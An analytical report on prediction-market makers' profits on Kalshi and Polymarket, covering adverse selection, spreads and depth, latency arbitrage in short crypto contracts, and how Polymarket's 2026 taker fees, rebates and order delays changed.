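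Both percentages are shares of accounts, not dollars, and neither accounts for the work involved. A depositor can put money in and do nothing more, while a maker has to keep changing offers and usually needs software.

The evidence that pool depositors lost money is still strong, because it agrees with the theory and doesn't depend on the comparison. A larger study also provides evidence that order-book makers did well. In *Who Wins and Who Loses in Prediction Markets?*, Akey, Grégoire and colleagues (2026) measured each account's profit and loss using 588 million Polymarket trades worth $67 billion. Successful traders mostly posted offers and waited, while unsuccessful ones mostly accepted other people's offers. The top 1% of winners took 76.5% of the profits. Winners tend to be makers, but a new maker could still have poor odds.

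### How makers can lose to informed traders and still profit

Kalshi records which side accepted the offer in every trade, so researchers can calculate what makers would have earned by holding their shares until settlement. Bartlett and O'Hara did this for 41.6 million trades made between July 2021 and March 2026 in two kinds of market. Single-name markets depend on one person or company, so a few people may already know the outcome. Broad markets depend on things like inflation, the S&P 500 or the price of Bitcoin, where inside knowledge is much rarer.

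Adverse selection was measured by how far prices moved when most of the buying over five minutes was on one side. The same imbalance moved prices further in single-name markets than in broad ones. Almost none of the movement reversed, which suggests that the traders had real information. Yet market makers earned more in the single-name markets.

| | Single-name markets | Broad markets |
|---|---|---|
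| Markets with at least one trade | 15,516 | 462,651 |
| Maker's average profit per contract | 1.91 cents | 0.82 cents |
| Contracts on which the maker won | 63.4% | 53.9% |
| Markets in which makers profited overall | 66.5% | 49.4% |
| Average YES price minus how often YES happened | 4.5 points | 0.2 points |

The spread alone could not have covered the losses. If 20% of the people buying at 50 cents know the outcome, the maker loses 50 cents on each of their contracts and needs to charge 10 cents above the fair price to break even. The average charge on Kalshi was about 3 cents, which is enough only if no more than 6% of buyers are informed. Using the most recent quotes, Bartlett and O'Hara found that makers charged 0.7 to 1.2 cents more in single-name markets than in broad ones, which is far too little to make up the difference.

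The rest of the income came from people who paid too much for YES. Single-name contracts priced in the forties resolved YES only 37% of the time. In single-name markets that resolved NO, makers gained $18.2 million from YES buyers and lost $12.0 million to NO buyers. Makers lost $1.7 million overall in single-name markets that resolved YES. The $12.0 million is more than makers lost to informed traders, because it includes losses to people who bought NO on a hunch and were right.

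A market on whether Jeff Bezos would attend the 2026 Super Bowl shows how makers' gains from other traders can offset their losses to informed ones. His stepson reportedly mentioned the family's plans at a fraternity event, and members of the fraternity bought NO. Makers lost money to them but still finished $29,274 ahead, because other people bought 518,000 YES contracts at an average of 19 cents.

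Makers lost more than they earned in a market on whether Netflix would say "Warner Bros" on an earnings call. An executive said "Warner Brothers", and the price of YES jumped to about 90 cents. The rules required the exact phrase, and over the next 40 minutes traders who noticed this bought 210,000 NO contracts. Makers lost $85,407 during the call. The loss came from stale prices, not inside information, since anyone could listen to the call and read the rules.

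In theory, other traders could remove the bias by selling YES when buyers overpay. Bartlett and O'Hara calculated that selling only to YES buyers in single-name markets would have made $9.9 million, compared with $4.6 million for makers who traded on both sides. But every market in the worst fifth for this strategy resolved YES, and the return for the risk taken was about a third lower. Makers who also buy YES from mistaken sellers have some protection when the event happens.

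The bias was close to zero in 2023 and 2024, then grew as Kalshi's volume rose in 2025 and early 2026. Makers' average profit stayed at about 1 to 3 cents a contract, because their losses on the contracts they got wrong grew too.

Makers may be able to anticipate some losses. Bartlett and O'Hara divided each market's trading into blocks of $500 and measured how one-sided recent blocks had been. One-sided trading modestly predicted makers' losses in single-name contracts priced between 30 and 70 cents. It didn't in broad markets, where one-sided trading mostly followed recent moves in assets such as Bitcoin that could still reverse. A maker in a single-name market could therefore widen the spread or withdraw after a run of trades on one side.

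The profit figures leave out Kalshi's fees. Since April 2025, makers on some contracts have paid up to 0.44 cents a contract, enough to take almost a quarter of the average profit in single-name markets and more than half of it in broad ones. The figures also assume that makers held every position to settlement. Kalshi doesn't identify accounts, so Bartlett and O'Hara checked this on Polymarket, where makers held 92% of their positions in single-event markets to settlement. The main analysis excludes politics, sports, weather and entertainment, so it doesn't cover the election contracts in the last section.

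Makers as a group can profit from trading with takers even when their average percentage return is negative. Other researchers have found that the average return for Kalshi's makers is negative when every contract counts equally. A buyer loses 100% on a losing 5-cent contract but gains only 5.3% on a winning 95-cent contract, and two-thirds of Kalshi's markets trade below 10 cents or above 90.

The result from broad markets may be more useful for understanding price gaps, because many of these markets depend on assets with a continuously quoted outside price. Makers there still earned 0.82 cents a contract before fees, or about $32 million in total, so they made more from other traders than they lost to those who watched outside prices. The average can hide large differences between makers, since some update their offers much faster than others.

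### Spreads and depth on Polymarket

Dubach recorded Polymarket's order books for 52 days in early 2026 and studied 600 markets, the 100 busiest and 500 chosen at random from those with at least 100 trades. The next table covers the 546 markets in his breakdown of spreads by price. The last column converts the spread into cents at the middle of each price range.

| Price of YES | Markets | Median spread, as a share of the price | Approximate spread |
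|---|---|---|---|
| 0–10 cents | 33 | 18.2% | 0.9 cents |
| 10–20 cents | 18 | 13.4% | 2.0 cents |
| 20–30 cents | 18 | 7.5% | 1.9 cents |
| 30–40 cents | 21 | 25.8% | 9.0 cents |
| 40–50 cents | 184 | 4.0% | 1.8 cents |
| 50–60 cents | 214 | 4.0% | 2.2 cents |
| 60–70 cents | 27 | 4.4% | 2.9 cents |
| 70–80 cents | 12 | 4.3% | 3.2 cents |
| 80–90 cents | 15 | 2.2% | 1.9 cents |
| 90–100 cents | 4 | 0.5% | 0.5 cents |

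The figures near 50 cents are close to Singh's average of 2.3 cents. Spreads on long shots are small in cents but large relative to price. Most of the other rows cover only a few markets, and the 9-cent figure may come from a handful of unusual ones. More than half of the 600 markets were about crypto.

Makers can earn less than the spread they post. Dubach also compared trade prices with the midpoint of the book at the time. In the 100 busiest markets, the median difference was almost zero, so the typical maker there may have earned nothing from the spread. This result is uncertain because Dubach sampled the book only once a minute, and the midpoint can move a long way in that time. But it fits the finding that makers' profits come mostly from the shares they hold to settlement.

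The study also found that Polymarket's public feed of order-book changes is a poor guide to who started a trade. Guesses based on the feed matched the blockchain record about 59% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. In one week, the estimated spread changed sign in two-thirds of the markets that Dubach could compare. This problem doesn't affect Singh's thesis, because Singh identified makers from blockchain transactions.

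The typical market had the equivalent of about 32 equally active makers, but the most concentrated had about three, so one maker leaving could remove a large part of its depth. Markets with more volume and those that had been open longer were deeper. After Dubach controlled for volume, age and price, markets close to resolution were no shallower than others. He compared different markets at one time, so makers may still withdraw from an individual market as its end approaches.

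Questions with many possible answers cost more to trade. *Who Aggregates Information?* measured the cost of buying YES on every outcome of 16,036 Polymarket questions. The cost above the $1 payout was about 10 cents higher for a question with ten outcomes than for one with two, and nearly all of the increase came from makers' markups. The increase disappeared when the sample included only outcomes whose latest trades were for at least 100 shares, so the extra cost was concentrated in small trades at poor prices.

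*A Portfolio Underwriting AMM for Tail Liquidity in Rare-Event Prediction Markets* (2026) examined 673 Polymarket markets on September 24, 2026, in which the less likely side cost between 0.5 and 5 cents. In the 159 markets with at least $100,000 of offers in the book, buying 10,000 shares of that side cost 12% more than the midpoint price. Many of the other markets didn't have enough offers to fill a large order.

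The paper proposes a pool that works like an insurer and sells long shots on many unrelated events at once, at an average of 1.63 times the midpoint price. In a simulation with $100,000 of capital, the pool was cheaper than the order book, or the only one able to fill the order, in 64% of the less liquid markets for orders of 10,000 shares. For orders of 100,000 shares, this was true in all of them. A replay over 30 months produced no losses for depositors and a median profit of about $1,460. The design relies on the events being unrelated, because a single shock could make several long shots pay out together. The replay also assumes that enough people would buy at those prices to fill the pool. Singh's depositors could not test this, because a constant product pool sells at the market price without a premium.

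## Polymarket's 2026 fees on fast crypto markets

Makers on Kalshi made money on average even in markets that follow an outside price, but that average doesn't show what happens in the seconds after the price moves. Polymarket's fast crypto markets are the clearest example, because the price of Bitcoin on a large exchange changes many times a second and largely determines each contract's value. To protect makers in these markets, Polymarket charged takers a fee and briefly delayed their orders in 2026.

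Each contract is a bet on whether a coin's price will rise or fall over a short period. A share of UP pays $1 if the closing price is at or above the opening price, and a share of DOWN pays $1 otherwise. According to *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (2026), the 15-minute Bitcoin contract began trading on October 9, 2025. Polymarket added five-minute contracts in February 2026, and a new one opens every five minutes around the clock. Kalshi lists 15-minute contracts of the same kind.

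### How an offer in an order book goes stale

Suppose a 15-minute Bitcoin contract has ten minutes left and Bitcoin is almost where it started. A share of UP is worth about 50.5 cents, and makers are offering to buy it at 50 and sell it at 51. If Bitcoin typically moves 2.4% a day, it typically moves 0.2% in ten minutes. If Bitcoin then jumps by 0.05% on Binance, the UP share is worth about 60 cents in the random-walk score model. A trader who sees the jump first can buy 100 shares at the old offer for $51 and make about $9 on average, and the maker loses the same amount.

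Order books don't remove the problem of stale prices. A maker can cancel an offer, which a pool cannot do. But the maker and the trader watch the same exchange, so the maker avoids the loss only by canceling before the trader takes the offer.

*Polymarket Introduces Dynamic Fees to Curb Latency Arbitrage in Short-Term Crypto Markets* (Chepkova, 2026) describes bots that watched for small delays between Polymarket and the big crypto exchanges, bought when the odds were near even, and sold moments later. At least one account apparently made thousands of these trades in a month and won nearly all of them.

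In *OpenMarket*, Young (2026) recorded Binance trades and Polymarket's 15-minute Bitcoin order books between February and May 2026 to measure how quickly Polymarket's bids follow Binance's price. Bitcoin moved by at least 0.05% within a second 15,148 times. In 4,272 of those cases, the best bid for UP moved in the same direction within two seconds, after a median of 347 milliseconds. The median excludes cases in which the bid took longer or didn't move. Some of the drops may have come from fast traders selling to stale bids, since that lowers the best bid just as a cancellation does.

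In the score model, a contract at 50 cents typically moves by about 1 cent in 347 milliseconds when ten minutes remain, and about 3 cents when one minute remains. These figures are the same for calm and volatile coins.

### The first fee

In its changelog, Polymarket (2026) dates its first fee on 15-minute crypto markets to January 5. Only takers paid it. DeFi Rate's *Polymarket Users Approve Of New Fees On 15-Minute Crypto Markets* quoted the fee on 100 shares as $0.20 at a price of 10 cents, $1.56 at 50 cents and $0.0025 at 99 cents. All three figures fit a fee per share of

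0.25 × (p × (1 − p))²

A table in Polymarket's *Maker Rebates Program* from later that month doesn't match the first figures. It lists the fee on 100 shares as $0.02 at 10 cents, $0.78 at 50 cents and $0.18 at 90 cents. These fees fit the same formula multiplied by the price p, so the curve gives a percentage of the money paid instead of an amount per share. At 50 cents, 100 shares cost $50, and 1.56% of that is $0.78. The changelog also gives the peak as 1.56%. Either Polymarket halved the fee within days, or the first figures were a mistake.

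The fees Polymarket collected fit the lower peak fee better. *Faster, Shorter, More Automated* (Armani, 2026) reports about $9.3 million in fees from the five-minute markets through the end of March, on about $2.3 billion of shares. That is an average of 0.4 cents a share, about half the lower peak and a quarter of the higher one. The average is below the peak because many trades happen at prices other than 50 cents, where the fee is lower. *Polymarket Fee Rollout* (Pine Analytics, 2026) estimated the average at about 60% of the peak for other markets with a similar fee curve.

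Polymarket paid makers all the fee proceeds from January 9 to 11, then cut their share to 20%. Before the cut, one trader quoted by DeFi Rate had praised the platform for keeping none of the proceeds.

### Later changes to the fee

The five-minute markets opened on February 12 with the same fee. On March 6, Polymarket extended it to all new crypto markets, including week-long ones. Polymarket began charging fees on college basketball and Italian football in February, and on most other subjects on March 30. Geopolitics markets still have no fees.

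The formula also changed. The table gives the fee on 100 shares of a fast Bitcoin contract. The late March row uses the formula and the 1.8% peak that Pine Analytics published just before the change.

| Schedule | Fee per share | At 10 cents | At 50 cents | At 90 cents | Makers' share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026, first reports | 0.25 × (p(1 − p))² | $0.20 | $1.56 | $0.20 | 100%, then 20% |
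| January 2026, Polymarket's table | 0.25 × p × (p(1 − p))² | $0.02 | $0.78 | $0.18 | 100%, then 20% |
| Late March 2026 | 0.072 × p × p(1 − p) | $0.06 | $0.90 | $0.58 | 20% |
| May 2026 | 0.07 × p(1 − p) | $0.63 | $1.75 | $0.63 | 20% |
| Since November 20, 2026 | 0.05 × p(1 − p) | $0.45 | $1.25 | $0.45 | 0% to 15% |

By May, Polymarket's fee schedule no longer had the extra factor of p, so the fee for buying UP at 10 cents was the same as for buying DOWN at 90 cents. The fee at 50 cents was roughly double its late March level.

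Since November 20, Polymarket has charged the 0.05 rate only on five-minute and 15-minute Bitcoin contracts. The rate on all other crypto contracts is 0.01, so a taker of a five-minute ether contract at 50 cents pays 0.25 cents a share, down from 1.75. In the score model, ether contracts move as fast as Bitcoin contracts with the same time left. Makers in ether markets are therefore about as exposed to stale prices as makers in Bitcoin markets, but the fee that deters fast traders is only a fifth as large.

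Polymarket changed its payments to makers on the same day. Until then, each maker got 20% of the crypto fees that their own filled offers generated, according to a later edition of Polymarket's *Maker Rebates Program*. Under the new volume tiers, Polymarket pays small makers nothing.

In the example above, a maker who loses 9 cents on a stale share and earns half a cent on an ordinary one needs 18 ordinary shares to recover the loss. With the May rebate of 0.35 cents a share, the maker needed about 10. Under the new system, a maker in the top tier needs about 13, and a small maker with no rebate needs 18 again.

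Polymarket also returns part of the fee to heavy takers. Polymarket says the top tier gets 60% back, which would cut the fee on a 50-cent share from 1.25 cents to about 0.5 cents, although the rebate also depends on the price. Bots that trade all day are the most likely to qualify, so occasional traders, who rarely catch a stale offer, pay the highest fees.

### Kalshi's fee

According to DeFi Rate, Kalshi's taker fee per contract is 0.07 × p × (1 − p) before rounding up, where p is the price in dollars, so it peaks at 1.75 cents when the price is 50 cents. Polymarket's crypto fee in May was the same apart from rounding.

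Polymarket charges makers nothing, while Kalshi charges them up to 0.44 cents a share. A maker who pays that maximum and earns half a cent a share from the spread keeps about 0.06 cents, before any losses on stale offers.

### Whether the fee matches the risk at each price

A fee protects makers equally at every price if it rises and falls with the distance the price can move before they react. The next table compares the fee with that distance in the score model, each as a percentage of its value at 50 cents.

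| Price of the share bought | Typical price move | First reported fee | Polymarket's January table | Fee since May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 cents | 26% | 4% | 0.4% | 19% |
| 10 cents | 44% | 13% | 3% | 36% |
| 20 cents | 70% | 41% | 16% | 64% |
| 50 cents | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 80 cents | 70% | 41% | 66% | 64% |
| 90 cents | 44% | 13% | 23% | 36% |
| 95 cents | 26% | 4% | 7% | 19% |

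At 10 cents, the price still moves 44% as much as at 50 cents, but the first reported fee was only 13% of its peak. Relative to the size of the price moves, the fee gave makers less than a third of the protection it gave them at 50 cents. If Polymarket's own January table is right, the mismatch was worse, and the fee also depended on which side a trader bought. Someone who bought UP at 10 cents on good news for Bitcoin would have paid almost nothing, while someone who bought DOWN at 90 cents on bad news would have paid nine times as much.

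A fee proportional to p(1 − p) keeps 36% of its peak at 10 cents, much closer to the model's 44%. At today's rates, the fee at that price is 0.45 cents, and a fee that matched the model exactly would be 0.55 cents.

Long-shot bettors pay for this protection through higher fees. A $10 bet at 10 cents cost $0.02 in fees under the January table and $0.63 in May, or more than 6% of the bet. Makers can also protect themselves by quoting wider spreads when prices are near $0 or $1.

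### Whether the fee matches the risk over time

Changing the fee curve doesn't fix a larger mismatch. The fee stays the same until the contract closes, but the price moves faster as the close approaches.

Suppose makers' offers lag Bitcoin by 347 milliseconds, and each offer starts half a cent from the contract's fair price. A fast trader accepts a stale offer only if the fair price has since moved by more than half a cent plus the fee. If these moves follow a bell curve, the fee on contracts priced near 50 cents reduces makers' losses to fast traders by the following share.

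| Fee per share | Ten minutes left | One minute left |
|---|---|---|
| 0.78 cents (Polymarket's January table) | 39% | 4% |
| 1.25 cents (since November) | 70% | 10% |
| 1.56 cents (first reports) | 84% | 14% |
| 1.75 cents (May) | 89% | 18% |

A moderate fee makes most trades against stale prices unprofitable with ten minutes left, because the price gaps are usually small. With a minute left, the typical move is 3 cents and most of these trades are still profitable after the fee. The fee also helps makers in an order book less than it helps depositors in a pool, because Polymarket keeps most of it. When a trade goes through, the maker loses the full price gap and gets back only the rebate.

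The real savings are probably smaller than in the table, since Bitcoin tends to move in bursts. Five-minute contracts are also riskier than 15-minute ones at the same fee, because they are always in the range where prices move quickly.

Chepkova argued that the fee, which she put at about 3.15% of a 50-cent contract, was more than the typical arbitrage profit. That percentage uses the first reported figure, and the article gives no data on the profits. Bots that buy and sell again moments later pay the fee twice if they take offers both times. A bot can avoid the second fee by holding its shares until the contract settles, which takes at most 15 minutes.

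In August 2026, Polymarket began settling these contracts on an average of recent prices instead of a single closing price, and since August 14 the average has covered the last 60 seconds. This makes the settlement price harder to manipulate but doesn't remove stale offers. The result is more certain when the last minute begins, so more contracts are near 0 or 100 cents by then. A contract still at 50 cents moves about as fast with a minute left as it would have with 20 seconds left under the old rule.

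### Delays on takers

Polymarket also holds takers' orders for a moment before matching them, which gives makers time to cancel. With a delay of 250 milliseconds, a maker who notices a Bitcoin move up to 250 milliseconds later than the taker can still cancel in time. The delay protects makers equally well against small and large moves, so it still helps in the last minute, when the fee does little. It barely affects the price's accuracy, because it makes the price at most a fraction of a second older.

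Polymarket has changed the length of the delay repeatedly. BitcoinEthereumNews' *Polymarket ends trading loophole for bitcoin quants* reported that Polymarket quietly removed a half-second delay after the five-minute markets opened. One trader called the old delay "basically free money" for makers.

By June, Polymarket was delaying takers' orders in crypto markets by 250 milliseconds. Takers could cancel during the delay, so a bot could send an order whenever Bitcoin moved and withdraw it if the move reversed. Polymarket ended this on June 5, according to *Polymarket Locks Taker Orders to Curb Automated Gaming* (2026). The exchange now holds the order and checks it again before matching it, and the taker cannot cancel in the meantime, according to Polymarket's *Order Lifecycle*.

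Polymarket cut the delay to 50 milliseconds on August 17 and raised it to 150 on September 4. It gave no reason for either change in its changelog. A 50-millisecond delay protects only makers who are nearly as fast as the traders they are avoiding. A longer delay can hurt ordinary takers, because the offer they tried to accept may be gone.

### What the data show about the fee's effect

No published study isolates the fee's effect on spreads, depth or makers' profits in these markets. Five-minute contracts have had a fee since their first day, so there is no earlier period to compare. The 15-minute Bitcoin contracts traded for about three months without a fee, but several other things changed around the time it was introduced.

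The day after the date its changelog gives for the fee, Polymarket introduced two tools for makers. One is an order that the exchange rejects if it would trade immediately, so a maker never pays the taker fee by accident. The other can cancel a maker's offers if their connection fails. Removing the half-second delay then hurt makers, and the new five-minute contracts drew away many of their customers. Armani found weekly volume in 15-minute contracts fell from $260 million to $143 million in one week in February. On April 28, Polymarket replaced its exchange software and deleted every open order.

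Qin and Yang (2026), in *Polymarket-v1 Database*, come closest to a proper test of the fees' effects. They assembled 1.2 billion trade records from November 2022 to April 2026 and used the staggered introduction of fees, first in crypto, then in sports, then in other subjects, as a natural experiment. But their main sample excludes the up-or-down contracts, and they acknowledge that other changes happened around the same time. Because their data covers completed trades rather than the order book, they estimate spreads indirectly and cannot measure depth.

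Young's order-book data begin five weeks after the fee began. The spread was usually one tick, the smallest price step the exchange allows (normally a cent). A one-tick spread cannot narrow further in response to rebates. A taker who buys at 51 cents when the fair price is 50.5 pays half a cent for the spread and, at the May rate, 1.75 cents in fees. Even if the rebates had narrowed the spread by a cent or two, takers would have gained little or nothing overall.

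Young also tested a model with 43 inputs for trading on the data. It predicted results slightly worse than Polymarket's prices did, and its simulated trades lost money after an assumed 1% fee and 0.5% for poor execution. This is evidence that the order book's prices were good forecasts. It is weaker evidence about whether traders can profit by racing to accept stale offers, because they can do that by seeing Bitcoin's price earlier, without forecasting better than the market.

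The volume figures are also inconclusive. Pine Analytics found that daily crypto volume fell from $100–120 million in early March to $73–100 million afterwards, which was within the normal range, but it had only 18 days of data after the wider fee began. Armani, who works for the data company Dune, classified 55% of the volume in five-minute markets and 62% in 15-minute markets as automated between mid-February and mid-March. Bots were clearly still trading, but without the same figures for December, it is unclear whether there were fewer of them. The figures also don't separate bots that take stale offers from bots with other strategies. Armani writes that rebates tighten spreads, but gives no spread measurements.

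The November 2026 change may be the best test of whether the fee protects makers. The fee fell by 86% on five-minute ether contracts and by 29% on five-minute Bitcoin contracts, while both kept the same trading rules and delay. If the fee protects makers, offers in ether markets should have become wider or smaller relative to those in Bitcoin markets.
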